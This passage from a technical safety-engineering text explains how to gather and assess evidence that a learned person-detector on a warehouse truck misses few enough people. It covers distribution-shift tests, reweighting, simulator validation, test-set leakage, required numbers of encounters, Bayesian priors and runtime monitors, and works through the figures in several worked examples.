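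A result that is not significant is weaker still, since the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. If one encounter in 200 at the site involves a kneeling person, a sample of 50 has a 78% chance of containing none, and no statistical method can find a difference that is absent from the sample. The easiest way for a developer to report "no significant difference" is to collect very little data. The assessor should therefore ask how small a difference the test could have detected.

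Equivalence tests remove this incentive by reversing the burden of proof. They assume that the populations differ by at least a stated margin unless there is strong evidence that they are similar. This approach suits the truck's third data requirement, which allows a difference of five percentage points in lighting. Suppose 60% of people in the site test set are in dim aisles, and a survey of the warehouse also finds 60%. If the survey covers only 50 encounters, the uncertainty is about 11 points either way, so the match proves little. Even with a perfect match, the developer needs about 260 encounters to show, at the 5% level, that the difference is under five points.

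Liu and Gandy extend equivalence testing to MMD. They also propose setting the margin from the test's ability to detect similarity, but this is a poor choice for safety because a smaller sample leads to a wider margin. The margin should come from the hazard analysis. That is hard for MMD, because an MMD of 0.1 is hard to translate into a number of missed people. It is much easier for the share of the data with a given lighting condition or posture.

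### How often the methods detect a shift

Rabanser and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They altered the target images in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing some images of one class. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected.

| Method | 10 target images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
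| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS tests on the output scores of an image classifier | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| MMD on features from an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Source-versus-target classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

With 100 images, every method missed more than half of the shifts. The shift most like a site with a different mix of postures was removing images from one class. The best method overall, KS tests on output scores, detected this 7% of the time with 100 images and 40% with 1,000. That method also has a weakness when used on the truck, because if the detector outputs "no person" for a kneeling worker, its scores may look just like those for an empty aisle.

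Pullu and colleagues repeated part of this benchmark in 2026, and their detection rates differed from the originals by three to five percentage points on average. They then ran the tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, after adding artificial changes to part of it. The KS tests raised an alarm everywhere, including in the unchanged part, and standard MMD did so in 98% of the unchanged part. Two columns of identification numbers caused the KS alarms, because the way the researchers drew the samples made those columns differ between samples.

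A faster approximation of MMD, with a threshold set on unchanged data, detected 80.4% of the strong changes with 3.2% false alarms. It detected none of the weak changes, which affected fewer than 0.6% of the rows, and kneeling is about that rare at the truck's site.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the type of shift. In the *ASK-NN* (2026) experiments, MMD was among the best tests when the average of the data changed, but a new nearest-neighbour test did best when only the spread changed.

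It is therefore better for a developer to try a method on deliberately introduced differences than to pick one from a published table and assume that it will work. For example, the developer can remove the kneeling people from a copy of the source data, or darken a tenth of its images, and count how often the test detects the change. Comparing random halves of the unaltered data gives the rate of false alarms. Both figures belong in the evidence alongside the p-value.

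### The Ben-David bound

None of these tests gives a miss rate for the new site. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on it for models that give yes-or-no answers. With probability 1 − *δ*, a model *h* satisfies:

*ε*(site) ≤ *ε*(source) + ½*d* + 4√[(2*v* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/*δ*)) ÷ *m*] + *λ*

Here *ε* is the model's error rate. The other terms refer to a family of models, such as all the detectors that training one network design could produce.

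| Term | Meaning | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| *ε*(source) | The model's error on the source population | Test the model on labelled source data |
| ½*d* | The largest change, between source and site, in how often any two models in the family disagree | Estimate it with a classifier trained to separate source images from site images |
| Square-root term | An allowance for estimating *d* from only *m* images of each kind; *v* measures how flexible the family is | Calculate it |
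| *λ* | The lowest total of source error and site error that any single model in the family could achieve | Label data from the site |

The limit quickly becomes too large to use. If the separating classifier correctly labels 60% of the images of each kind, *d* is roughly 2 × (1 − 0.4 − 0.4) = 0.4, and half of that adds 20 percentage points to the limit. With 10,000 images of each kind, *δ* = 5% and a very simple family (*v* = 10), the square-root term adds another 57 points. Neural networks have far higher values of *v*, so the limit would exceed 100%.

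The more basic obstacle is *λ*, which concept drift makes large. Suppose the truck's model also judges whether a person is too close, and the new site runs its trucks faster. Then *d* can be zero even though no single model can be right at both sites. A developer can detect this only with labels from the new site, and with enough of them can measure the detector's misses directly, without the bound.

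Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, develop a tighter limit for a specific model. "ODD" here stands for overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy, not operational design domain. They train a second model, called a critic, to agree with the first on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on site data. The amount of disagreement indicates how wrong the first model could be. But they too lack site labels for *λ*, so they set it to zero by assuming that the same labelling rule applies to source and site data. This assumption is reasonable for detecting whether a person is present, but much less so for judging whether the person is too close.

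Two sites can both be consistent with all the source data and still need different answers for inputs that the data lacks, so no method that learns from the source alone can guarantee a low error at both (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that having the same rule for the right answers at the source and the new site is not enough for a guarantee. The two must also have similar inputs, and a single model must be able to do well at both.

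For certification, an unlabelled comparison is most useful as a reason to reject data or collect more. The assessor needs labelled encounters from the site before accepting the detector.

### Reweighting test results to the site

Developers often have plenty of labelled test results from elsewhere and a survey of conditions at the new site. They can then give each result a weight:

weight = share of the condition at the site ÷ share of the condition in the test set

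The truck's test set has 1,000 encounters, 90% in bright aisles and 10% in dim ones, while 60% of encounters at the site are in dim aisles. A bright encounter gets a weight of 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 and a dim one a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6. The weighted miss rate is 1.24%, the same as in the original calculation for this site.

The price is a loss of precision, because 100 dim encounters now carry 60% of the total weight. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) gives a standard formula for the effective sample size, which Kish published in 1965:

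effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

= (900 × 0.44 + 100 × 6)² ÷ (900 × 0.44² + 100 × 6²) ≈ 1,000² ÷ 3,778 ≈ 265

The 1,000 encounters give about as much precision as 265 from the site itself. Even this is optimistic for the truck, because the formula uses only the weights and ignores that the misses occur mainly in the heavily weighted dim aisles. A direct calculation with the two known miss rates gives about 173 site encounters. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, warn that a common version of the formula rests on so many approximations that it is hard to justify as more than a rule of thumb.

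According to *proxymate* (2026), reweighting gives the right answer on average if every condition at the site occurs in the test data and the same condition leads to the same results in both places. If the test set contains no kneeling people, the weight for kneeling is the site's share divided by zero, and the method fails. If the dim aisles in the test set were filmed with a different camera, the calculation will still produce a result, but the 2% miss rate may not apply to the site.

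A large effective sample size does not rule out this second kind of failure. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) simulated medical trials and compared two sets of weights as the target population became less like the trial population. The effective sample size fell from 828 to 134 with the first set, but only from 899 to 644 with the second, because the model behind the second set did not capture the shift. The second set's bias was four to seven times larger. The truck's developer could make the same mistake by weighting only for lighting when the site also has far more people with trolleys.

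### Validating simulated data

In a hypothetical truck test, a simulator can place a child-sized figure or a fallen worker in front of the truck without endangering anyone. The developer still has to show that the simulator's results apply to the real warehouse. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 lists four attributes for judging a virtual test toolchain (the whole set of simulation tools).

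| Attribute | What the developer has to demonstrate | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness for purpose | The tools suit the test objective and the operating environment | The camera model covers glare and light down to 10 lux |
| Capability | The tests can reveal faults, within stated limits and tolerances | The tests expose a detector deliberately trained without kneeling people |
| Correctness | The code and calculations are sound | Doubling the distance from a small lamp cuts its light to a quarter |
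| Accuracy | The virtual tests reproduce real results | The detector misses the same people in real scenes and in simulated copies of them |

To show that a simulation is accurate, developers first check the models of the surroundings and the camera separately, then together. For a detector, TR 5469 suggests arguments that the rendering is realistic, measurements that link simulated and real images, and trials of whether human observers can tell the two apart. The observer trials are the weakest of these, because a network may rely on details of texture or noise that people ignore.

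A better comparison uses the detector itself. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) tests three fixed driving models on real road images and synthetic copies that match them frame by frame. The truck's developer could stage 300 scenes with volunteers and rebuild each one in the simulator. If the detector misses 12 people in the real scenes and 11 in the copies, but only three misses occur in both a real scene and its copy, the simulator is a poor guide to what makes the detector fail, even though the totals are close.

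The overlap also determines how much real testing the simulator can replace. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses paired tests to correct the results of a much larger set of simulations, which gives a more precise estimate of real performance. If the correlation between paired results is *r*, the method can at best reduce the variance of the estimate to 1 − *r*² of its original value. With three shared misses, the correlation is 0.23, and the 300 real scenes give at best the precision of about 317. With ten shared misses, the correlation is 0.87, and they give at best the precision of about 1,200. The gain applies only to the kinds of scene in the pairs.

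A recent industrial study shows how uneven a simulator can be. For *FactoryBench* (2026), researchers recorded a small robot arm picking up and placing objects, then replayed the commands in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. They compared 1,155 pairs of real and simulated runs:

| Quantity | Typical difference between real and simulated runs |
|---|---|
| Joint angles | 3.65° (mean) |
| Position of the tool | 13.16 mm (mean) |
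| Orientation of the tool | 2,605 milliradians, or about 149° (median) |

A single overall score would have hidden the failure in orientation. Part of that failure may come from the set-up, since *FactoryNet* (2026) reports that this campaign and the laboratory used different grippers. Whether 13 mm matters depends on the use. It would be negligible for the truck's distance to a person but could ruin a test of a gripper.

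*FactoryNet* also describes a less obvious bias. Its developers kept only simulated faults that had a physical effect, which favoured faults that are easy to detect. The truck's developer would introduce a similar bias by discarding simulated images in which the person is barely visible.

Both projects deal with motion data, but simulated camera images differ from real ones in other ways. *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data* (2026), which used the same simulator for an industrial fruit-handling scene, lists texture, lighting and surface properties among the differences. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes the gap between simulation and reality as many separate gaps, so a developer has to check each one that could affect a hazard. For example, an accurate model of the truck's brakes is no evidence that the simulated reflective strips look realistic.

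### Models whose training data nobody can inspect

Many developers now build a detector by adjusting a pre-trained model with a few thousand images of their own, instead of training one from scratch. The pre-trained model is often a foundation model, which its supplier trained on a huge and varied collection of data for many uses. The supplier may not disclose what was in that collection, in which case developers can check their own warehouse images but not the data that shaped most of the model's behaviour.

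Tests have to replace the missing inspection of the training data. The most important evidence is a labelled test set from the site, with enough examples of each dangerous condition. The developer should collect it after the supplier has fixed the model, because older public images may have been in the training data, and the model could score well on those by having memorised them. The developer also needs a frozen copy of the model, because if the supplier can update it remotely, the truck may no longer be running the version the developer tested.

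Unlabelled images can add some evidence. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for cases where one party supplies a model and another uses it. The supplier trains a small program that uses signals such as the model's confidence to estimate the probability that each answer is correct. The program estimates the model's accuracy on the supplier's labelled test data and on the user's unlabelled data. If a statistical test shows that accuracy has fallen by less than a chosen margin, the output is "suitable"; otherwise it is "inconclusive". On satellite images of land use, the method detected every drop in accuracy of more than three percentage points.

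Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure reliable probabilities at the new site without assumptions about how it differs from the old one. A confident mistake would distort the program's result. The method also assesses average accuracy, which is too coarse for the truck. If kneeling people make up one encounter in 200, missing all of them would lower accuracy by only half a percentage point.

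The developer can also compare the model with a second one, since disagreements between them can point to difficult images. However, TR 5469 warns that models trained on data from the same source are likely to share its gaps. When neither supplier discloses its data, the developer cannot establish that the models are independent, because both suppliers may well have collected the same pictures from the internet.

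There is a good case for refusing models with undisclosed training data in safety functions, because an assessor who accepts one is in effect accepting a safety component whose specification is secret. The assessor cannot check whether the training data covers the hazards in the hazard analysis, or review the data sources for deliberate tampering, a check that TR 5469 recommends. An attacker could have planted images that teach the model to ignore anyone wearing a certain logo, and a site test would expose this only if someone wore that logo during the test.

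However, a complete record of poor data does not make a detector safe. A model trained on a vast mixture of images may work better in an unfamiliar warehouse than one trained on 20,000 well-documented pictures of a different one. Broad pre-training may partly explain why Grounding DINO did so well in the Amazon warehouse trial. A strict ban would also rule out many detectors built on widely used pre-trained models, including some whose training images are open to inspection.

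It makes more sense to base the decision on the detector's role and on what the assessor can see. If the detector alone stops the truck, the assessor should refuse a model with undisclosed training data, although a supplier could still qualify by showing the assessor its records in confidence. If a certified laser scanner triggers the stop, and the detector therefore qualifies for usage level C, site tests and a frozen copy of the model may be enough.

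## Showing that the trained model performs well enough in its environment

The three detectors in the Amazon warehouse trial had the same training images but performed very differently on site. An assessor who had examined only the training data would have had no basis for preferring one detector over another. Relevant data makes a good model more likely, but the developer still has to test the trained model on encounters like those at the site, and on enough of them to support the claim that it performs well enough there.

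### Keeping the test independent

The main test set should follow the operational profile, which is how often each condition occurs in use. For the truck, the simplest way to do this is to choose some weeks in advance, record every encounter on every shift, and label them all, including the dull and awkward ones. Reweighting can partly correct a test set collected elsewhere, but it cannot add conditions that the set lacks.

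The test images must also be independent of the training images. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 suggests enforcing this through process rules, software tools, or a separate testing team or organisation. Without such controls, information about the test images can reach the model during training, a problem called leakage.

Leakage often comes from splitting video frames at random. Suppose the developer records 400 encounters of 50 frames each, then randomly assigns 80% of the 20,000 frames to training and 20% to testing. The chance that none of the other 49 frames from a test frame's encounter are in the training set is about 0.2⁴⁹, which is effectively zero. Almost every test image then has a near-duplicate in the training set, so a model that had only memorised its training images would score well. Cross-validation, which repeats the training and testing with different splits,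 has the same flaw if it splits individual frames.

The developer should therefore keep larger units whole, so that everything from one unit goes to the same side of the split.

| Unit kept whole | Leak removed | Leak that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Encounter | Near-identical frames | The same worker, in the same vest, on another day |
| Person | Familiar faces, clothes and gaits | The same racking, floor and lamps |
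| Building | Familiar backgrounds | The same camera unit and the same habits of the recording team |

How to separate test data from training data depends on where the developer claims the truck will work. If it will work in only one warehouse, it is sensible to train on images from that warehouse, and the test can use images from later weeks there. If the developer wants to sell it to any warehouse, the test has to use whole buildings that were kept out of training. The number of buildings then matters more than the number of images, because 10,000 encounters in two buildings are weak evidence of how the truck will perform in a third.

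Using a test set repeatedly also causes leakage. Suppose the developer tries 20 versions of the detector on the same 300 encounters, and each version really misses 1% of people. Any one version has a 4.9% chance of a perfect score by luck. If the versions' errors were unrelated, there would be a 63% chance that at least one version scored perfectly, and the developer would submit that one. The final test set should stay sealed until the developer has chosen a model.

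### Small changes and known defects

Each test image captures one moment, but the detector should give the same answer if the worker leans slightly further or the lamp is slightly dimmer. The developer can check this by making, say, 200 altered copies of each image and recording the share in which the detector still finds the person. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, prefer this share to a yes-or-no test of whether any copy causes an error, since hardly any model would pass that test. They also compare each answer with the correct one, because a classifier that outputs "dog" for every image is stable but useless.

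Training for stability can reduce accuracy. When Dong and colleagues trained a traffic-sign detector for a small ground robot to resist deliberate disturbances, its mean average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81.

A tester can also look for particular weaknesses. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, borrow this idea from conventional software testing, where testers look for recurring mistakes such as division by zero. The tester picks a type of defect and a measure of whether the test data could expose it, then adds images until the measure reaches its target. If the model's score drops on the new images, the tester has found a weakness. The tester then moves on to another type of defect.

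Sahu and Carlan tried this on a stop-sign recogniser and on a model that labels the parts of a railway scene, including the track. They scored the railway model by how much its labelled regions overlapped the correct ones.

| Model and measure | Change to the test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs: share missed | Artificial snow | 3.33% | 32.6% |
| Railway scenes: overlap | Artificial fog | 57.68% | 43.87% |
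| Railway scenes: overlap | Random sensor noise | 57.89% | Under 5% |

The railway test set had looked thorough, with examples of 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, but fog was not one of the labels. However, drawing snow or fog over every image is a crude substitute for real weather, so these results are reasons to collect real examples. For the truck, the list of defects might include a smeared lens, motion blur, flare from reflective strips, and people who appear split in two behind a rack upright.

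The results of such tests must stay separate from those of the main test. Dong and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which looks for failures, from assessment testing, which estimates how often they will happen. Sahu and Carlan select images because the model does badly on them, so a miss rate that included those images would partly measure how hard the testers had looked for failures.

### How many encounters are enough

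The formula for the number of images in a cell also applies to the whole test. If the detector misses nobody in *n* independent encounters, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is the value of *p* that satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The limit is therefore about 3/*n*.

| Upper limit to be shown | Encounters without a miss | Recording time at 20 encounters an hour |
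|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,498 hours |

A detector has to miss far fewer people than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. In the longest of these tests, a detector with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000 passes only 5% of the time. At 1 in 30,000 the chance is 37%, and at 1 in 100,000 it is 74%. Allowing one miss raises the number of encounters needed to about 47,400, and allowing two raises it to about 63,000. The developer has to decide before the test how many misses to allow, because extending a failed test until the figures look acceptable weakens the 95% confidence. Retraining the model to remove a miss creates a new model, so the count of encounters starts again.

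A perfect overall result can leave the hazardous conditions almost untested. If one encounter in 200 involves a kneeling person, 3,000 encounters include about 15. Detecting all 15 is consistent with a miss rate of up to 18% for kneeling people. At that rate, kneeling people alone would account for 9 misses in every 10,000 encounters. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates failure probabilities separately for each situation, and the truck's developer should do the same. With 299 kneeling encounters and no miss, the upper limit on the miss rate for kneeling people drops to 1%, and they would account for at most 1 miss in every 20,000 encounters.

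The encounters must also be independent. If the 300 kneeling images show just 30 people, and the detector either finds a person in all ten of their images or misses them in all ten, the images count as only 30 encounters. The upper limit on the miss rate after a test with no misses is then 9.5% instead of 1%.

It is less clear how much milder forms of dependence matter. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) thought the effect negligible when failures are absent or rare, but asked for more research. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) cite later work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect. An assessor should follow the later results and check how many different people, days and places the encounters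 cover.

### The miss rate the truck can afford

The truck's target is one dangerous failure per million hours, the limit that performance level *d* sets for the hardware. The truck meets 20 people an hour, but most of them see it and step aside. Suppose one encounter in 2,000 is dangerous, meaning that the truck would injure the person if it did not stop. That is one dangerous encounter per 100 hours, so:

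permitted miss rate = (1 failure per 1,000,000 hours) ÷ (1 dangerous encounter per 100 hours) = 1 in 10,000

At the customer's dim warehouse, the detector misses 1.24% of people:

0.0124 × 1 dangerous encounter per 100 hours = 1.24 dangerous failures per 10,000 hours

This is 124 times the target. The earlier figure of 250,000 times included every miss, even those where the person got out of the way.

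Both inputs to the new figure need evidence. If one encounter in 200 is dangerous, the permitted miss rate falls to a tenth of its value. The calculation also assumes that the detector works as well in dangerous encounters as in ordinary ones. This is doubtful because a kneeling worker is harder to detect and slower to get away. If a fifth of the dangerous encounters involve kneeling people and the detector misses 10% of them, the miss rate in dangerous encounters is 0.8 × 1.24% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 3%, or about 300 times the target.

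The detector can't use the whole allowance, because cameras and brakes fail too. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) gives an example in which the hardware and the learned model each receive half. For the truck, that would mean a miss rate of 1 in 20,000 and a test of 59,914 encounters without a miss.

A model's error rate on single images can also be a misleading guide to how often the system will miss a sign. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works out the requirements for a system that warns pilots of no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The system examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least six. It may fail to confirm a sign in no more than 2 taxi operations in 10,000. If the model missed the sign in 10% of images and the misses were independent, the chance of seven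 or more misses would be about 1 in 20,000, well within the target. But if the misses always occurred together, for example because dirt on the sign spoiled all 12 images, the chance would be 1 in 10, which is 500 times the target.

Pai accepts that successive images are related, and assumes they are independent only to write the requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic sequences. Pai also argues that the requirements describe a tolerable worst case. That claims too much for the 10% figure, because a model could meet it exactly and the system could still fall far short of its own requirement. The truck's test should therefore count whole encounters, each ending in a timely stop or a failure.

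### Adding a conventional safeguard

Braband and Schäbe suggest backing up a learned model with a simpler conventional system that checks its dangerous decisions. Suppose the truck also has a laser scanner that can stop it, and the scanner fails in 1 in 1,000 dangerous encounters. There are 10,000 such encounters in a million hours.

| Arrangement | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
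| Detector alone | 124 |
| Scanner alone | 10 |
| Both, with independent failures | 0.124 |
| Both, if the detector also misses half of the people the scanner misses | 5 |

With independent failures, the pair beats the target by a factor of eight. In the last row it misses the target by a factor of five, although neither device is worse on average. This could easily happen if, for example, a pallet blocks the scanner's beam and hides most of a kneeling worker from the camera at the same moment. Zhao, Banks and colleagues describe the general problem that a hard case for one channel is often hard for the other, and they regard the question of how to split a reliability target between two such channels as open.

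TR 5469 recommends diversity, for example in sensors, training data, labelling rules and development teams. Diversity makes shared failures less likely, but the developer still needs to measure the detector's miss rate among the people the scanner misses. To meet the target, this rate can be as high as 10%, and 29 encounters without a detector miss would be enough to show it, compared with 29,956 otherwise. However, all 29 must be encounters in which the scanner fails, in roughly the mix that occurs at the site. The developer would probably have to stage them, and would still need evidence for the scanner's own failure rate.

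### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The 3/*n* rule ignores everything the developer knew before the test. Its 95% means that if the miss rate were above the limit, a test with no misses would happen at most 5% of the time. This is different from the probability that the detector is good enough, which Bayesian methods do give. They start from a prior, which describes how likely each possible miss rate was before the test, and update it with the results.

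However, hardly anyone can justify a complete prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) warns that choosing a prior for mathematical convenience adds assumptions nobody has defended, and that these matter most when the test produces no failures. The paper's method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial statement of prior belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000". It then considers every prior that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

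If the test has no misses, the worst prior puts the assessor's confidence *θ* on a miss rate exactly at the stated goal *ε*. It puts the rest just above the claimed limit *p*, where a bad detector is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After *n* encounters:

confidence that the miss rate is at most *p* = *θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ ÷ [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

For the truck, *p* is 1 in 10,000. With *ε* at 1 in 100,000, the developer needs the following tests to reach 95%:

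| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,302 |
| 50% | 32,715 |
| 10% | 57,127 |
| The 3/*n* rule, with no prior | 29,956 |

A strong prior shortens the test by almost three-quarters, but a prior confidence below about 56% lengthens it. The comparison is loose because the two kinds of 95% mean different things. This prior can't support a claim better than 1 in 100,000, however long the test.

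The advantage also shrinks quickly once failures occur. In an example about self-driving cars, the method needed 69 million miles without a fatality, while the classical calculation needed 275 million. In another example, with one fatality, it needed 3.9 billion miles, more than three times as many as an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a flat prior.

### What prior confidence relevant data can earn

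The developer might argue that careful data work justifies the 90%. Zhao, Banks and colleagues propose a similar argument, in which each stage of development reduces or estimates part of the model's error, though they call this mapping an initial idea. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest a harder test for any such figure, which is to ask what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks in the past turned out to be as good as hoped.

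Learned safety components have too short a history for anyone to answer that, and the Amazon trial is not encouraging. Relevance evidence can show an assessor that a test result applies to the site. It gives very little indication of whether a model misses 1 person in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and without other support it should not raise the prior confidence above the break-even point.

It has a better claim when the truck moves to a second warehouse. Zhao, Salako and colleagues examine a car that moves to a new city, where the assessor has some confidence that the roads are no more dangerous than in the old one. Suppose the truck has already passed its 8,302 encounters at the first warehouse. Their formula gives these additional tests at the second:

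| Confidence that the second warehouse is no harder for the truck | Further encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 2,420 |
| 80% | About 21,900 |

At 80%, the developer would need more encounters than the 8,302 required at the first site, because the method carries over only the comparison between the two warehouses and no direct belief about the miss rate at the second. A comparison of images and surveys could support a high figure if both sites had the same lighting, racking and workwear, but 99% would be hard to justify with statistical tests that often overlook real differences. In most cases a new test at the second site would be easier to defend.

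### Adding up the risk cell by cell

Dong and colleagues take a different route, which combines the operational profile with the robustness checks. They divide all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer. For each cell they estimate how often the site will produce such inputs and what share of them the model gets wrong. The total is:

probability of error = Σ (share of inputs in the cell × error rate in the cell)

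The truck's 1.24% is the same sum with only two cells, bright and dim. One of their demonstrations used 62,500 cells, on a problem posed by Siemens Mobility that takes two numbers as input.

| Measure in the Siemens problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Errors on the held-back test data | 1.80% |
| Average error across cells, all counted equally | 0.30% |
| Error weighted by the operational profile | 0.49% |
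| 97.5% upper limit on the weighted error | 0.49% |

Weighting raised the estimate because the model made its mistakes where inputs were most common, a pattern that an unweighted average would have hidden.

If the data represents the operational profile, as Dong and colleagues assume, the errors on the test data are already a fair estimate of the errors in use, so the gap between 0.49% and 1.80% is suspicious. They attribute it to the model's robustness, but it could also come from how they treat empty cells, which contain no data and therefore no known correct answer. For these cells, they take a vote among the model's own outputs and treat the winner as correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell therefore gets a perfect score there. If the truck's data has no kneeling workers, the detector could output "no person" for all of them and the method would count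 every one as correct.

For images, there are too many cells to examine, so the method samples the neighbourhoods of existing images instead. The calculation therefore leaves out conditions that nobody photographed. The very tight upper limit doesn't account for any of these doubts. The method is good for finding which errors matter most at a site whose conditions the data already covers, but it is poorly suited to revealing gaps in that coverage.

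### Whether a learned model can have a failure rate

All these calculations assume that the detector's misses have a rate, and some safety engineers object to that on principle. Functional-safety standards reserve failure rates for hardware, and a detector's misses are systematic failures. Pai notes that established aviation guidance deliberately avoids failure probabilities for software and relies instead on how rigorously the software was developed.

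Supporters reply that the randomness comes from the inputs. Pai defines the failure probability as the total probability of the inputs that the model gets wrong, which is well defined even though the model never varies. Zhao, Banks and colleagues equate it with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens Mobility and the certification company TÜV Rheinland, would count it against the allowance for random hardware failures. They go a little far in calling the model's behaviour random, but their practical point is strong. Leaving the detector's misses out of the safety calculation amounts to counting them as zero, and for the truck the true figure is 124 times the target.

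The functional safety standard IEC 61508 already allows statistical evidence about software through "proven in use" arguments, which rest on long operation without failures. The problem is how long that operation must last. Braband and Schäbe put the requirement for SIL 4 at 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years for a single machine, and conclude that assessors will have to analyse the model itself.

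The opponents' best argument is that engineers who are given a failure rate may treat the detector like a relay, although its miss rate quadrupled when the lighting changed and a second copy would miss the same people. Worse, an average can make a known fault look tolerable. If the detector misses everyone who kneels at one low shelf, that may add very little to the overall rate, even though the worker who restocks the shelf every morning is missed every time they kneel there.

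The supporters are right that the calculation has to include the miss rate, though the opponents are also right about how people may use it. TR 5469 points towards a workable position by allowing a statistical limit on a model's errors for a given distribution of inputs, assuming the test data is similar enough to the data in use. The truck's certificate could therefore state a miss rate for one frozen model, one type of camera and one described warehouse, and add it to the hardware failure rates. The developer should still have to correct every repeatable miss that testing reveals, or protect people from it in another way, however small its share of the total.

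## Keeping the evidence valid after installation

A certificate for one frozen model, one type of camera and one described warehouse is accurate on the day of the test, but the warehouse then changes. An electrician fits new lamps, the company buys different jackets, a technician replaces a broken camera, or low winter sun reaches the loading bay. A new product line may fill the racks with boxes the size of a crouching person. Most of the people who make these changes do not know about the dataset.

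### Data drift and concept drift in a running warehouse

All these changes cause data drift. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 adds the example of a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage. It says developers should look for such causes during the risk analysis and plan for them.

The report's example of concept drift resembles the earlier one of the faster truck. A model determines how close an operator may come to a machine, and the distance it accepts becomes too short when somebody raises the machine's speed. The report defines concept drift as coming with a change in the inputs, but the inputs in this example stay the same, and the example is the better guide. Since no check on the inputs would detect a change in speed, the truck's controller should not start if the speed setting differs from the certified one.

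### The site acceptance test

Before release, the developer tests the installed truck in the customer's warehouse, because results from elsewhere are not enough. Patel and Jung (2026) show why in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. They studied a laser-based car detector that rejects its own uncertain detections to keep wrong detections below a set limit. They chose the uncertainty threshold in one condition and used it unchanged in another. When they counted single frames, wrong detections exceeded the limit in some transfers to greater distances, to rain, and to a different dataset and detector. But frames from one recording are not independent, and when they counted whole recordings, there were too few to tell whether the limit held. They conclude that a target met in one condition is evidence for another only after a test in that other condition.

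Some thresholds stayed within the limit after a transfer, but they rejected most of the correct detections. An acceptance test therefore needs pass limits for both missed people and unnecessary stops.

The truck's developer first checks that the model version, camera height and exposure match the certified ones, and measures the lighting again. The developer then tests the truck on labelled encounters from the site, with volunteers staging the rare postures. Next, the developer triggers each monitor, for example by switching off a row of lamps or smearing the lens, and checks that the truck reacts in time. Finally, the truck does two weeks of ordinary work with a person at the controls, so that the developer can measure how often it stops unnecessarily.

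### Three kinds of runtime monitor

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they check.

An ODD monitor compares measured conditions with fixed limits, as a light sensor does when it stops the truck below 10 lux. Because the monitor usually follows written rules, engineers can verify it by conventional methods, but they still need to set the limits carefully. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) refined limits on light, fog, rain and speed for automated valet parking with a program that learned from simulations. For one combination of light, fog and sun angle, the resulting rules exclude speeds above 43.79 km/h, but allow speeds above 56.64 km/h in rain of up to 1.84 cm an hour. An engineer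 should question a rule like that before a vehicle enforces it.

The second kind of monitor checks for images unlike the training images. The third examines the model's behaviour, such as its internal features or its uncertainty.

Dario and colleagues tried one of each on a model that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were absent from training, and the model was wrong on 20.2% of them. These percentages follow from their results:

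| Monitor | Model's errors caught | Correct results wrongly rejected | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD limits on position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 21% |
| Unfamiliar brightness, colour or detail | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Unusual internal features | 20% | 8% | 11% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% | 41% |

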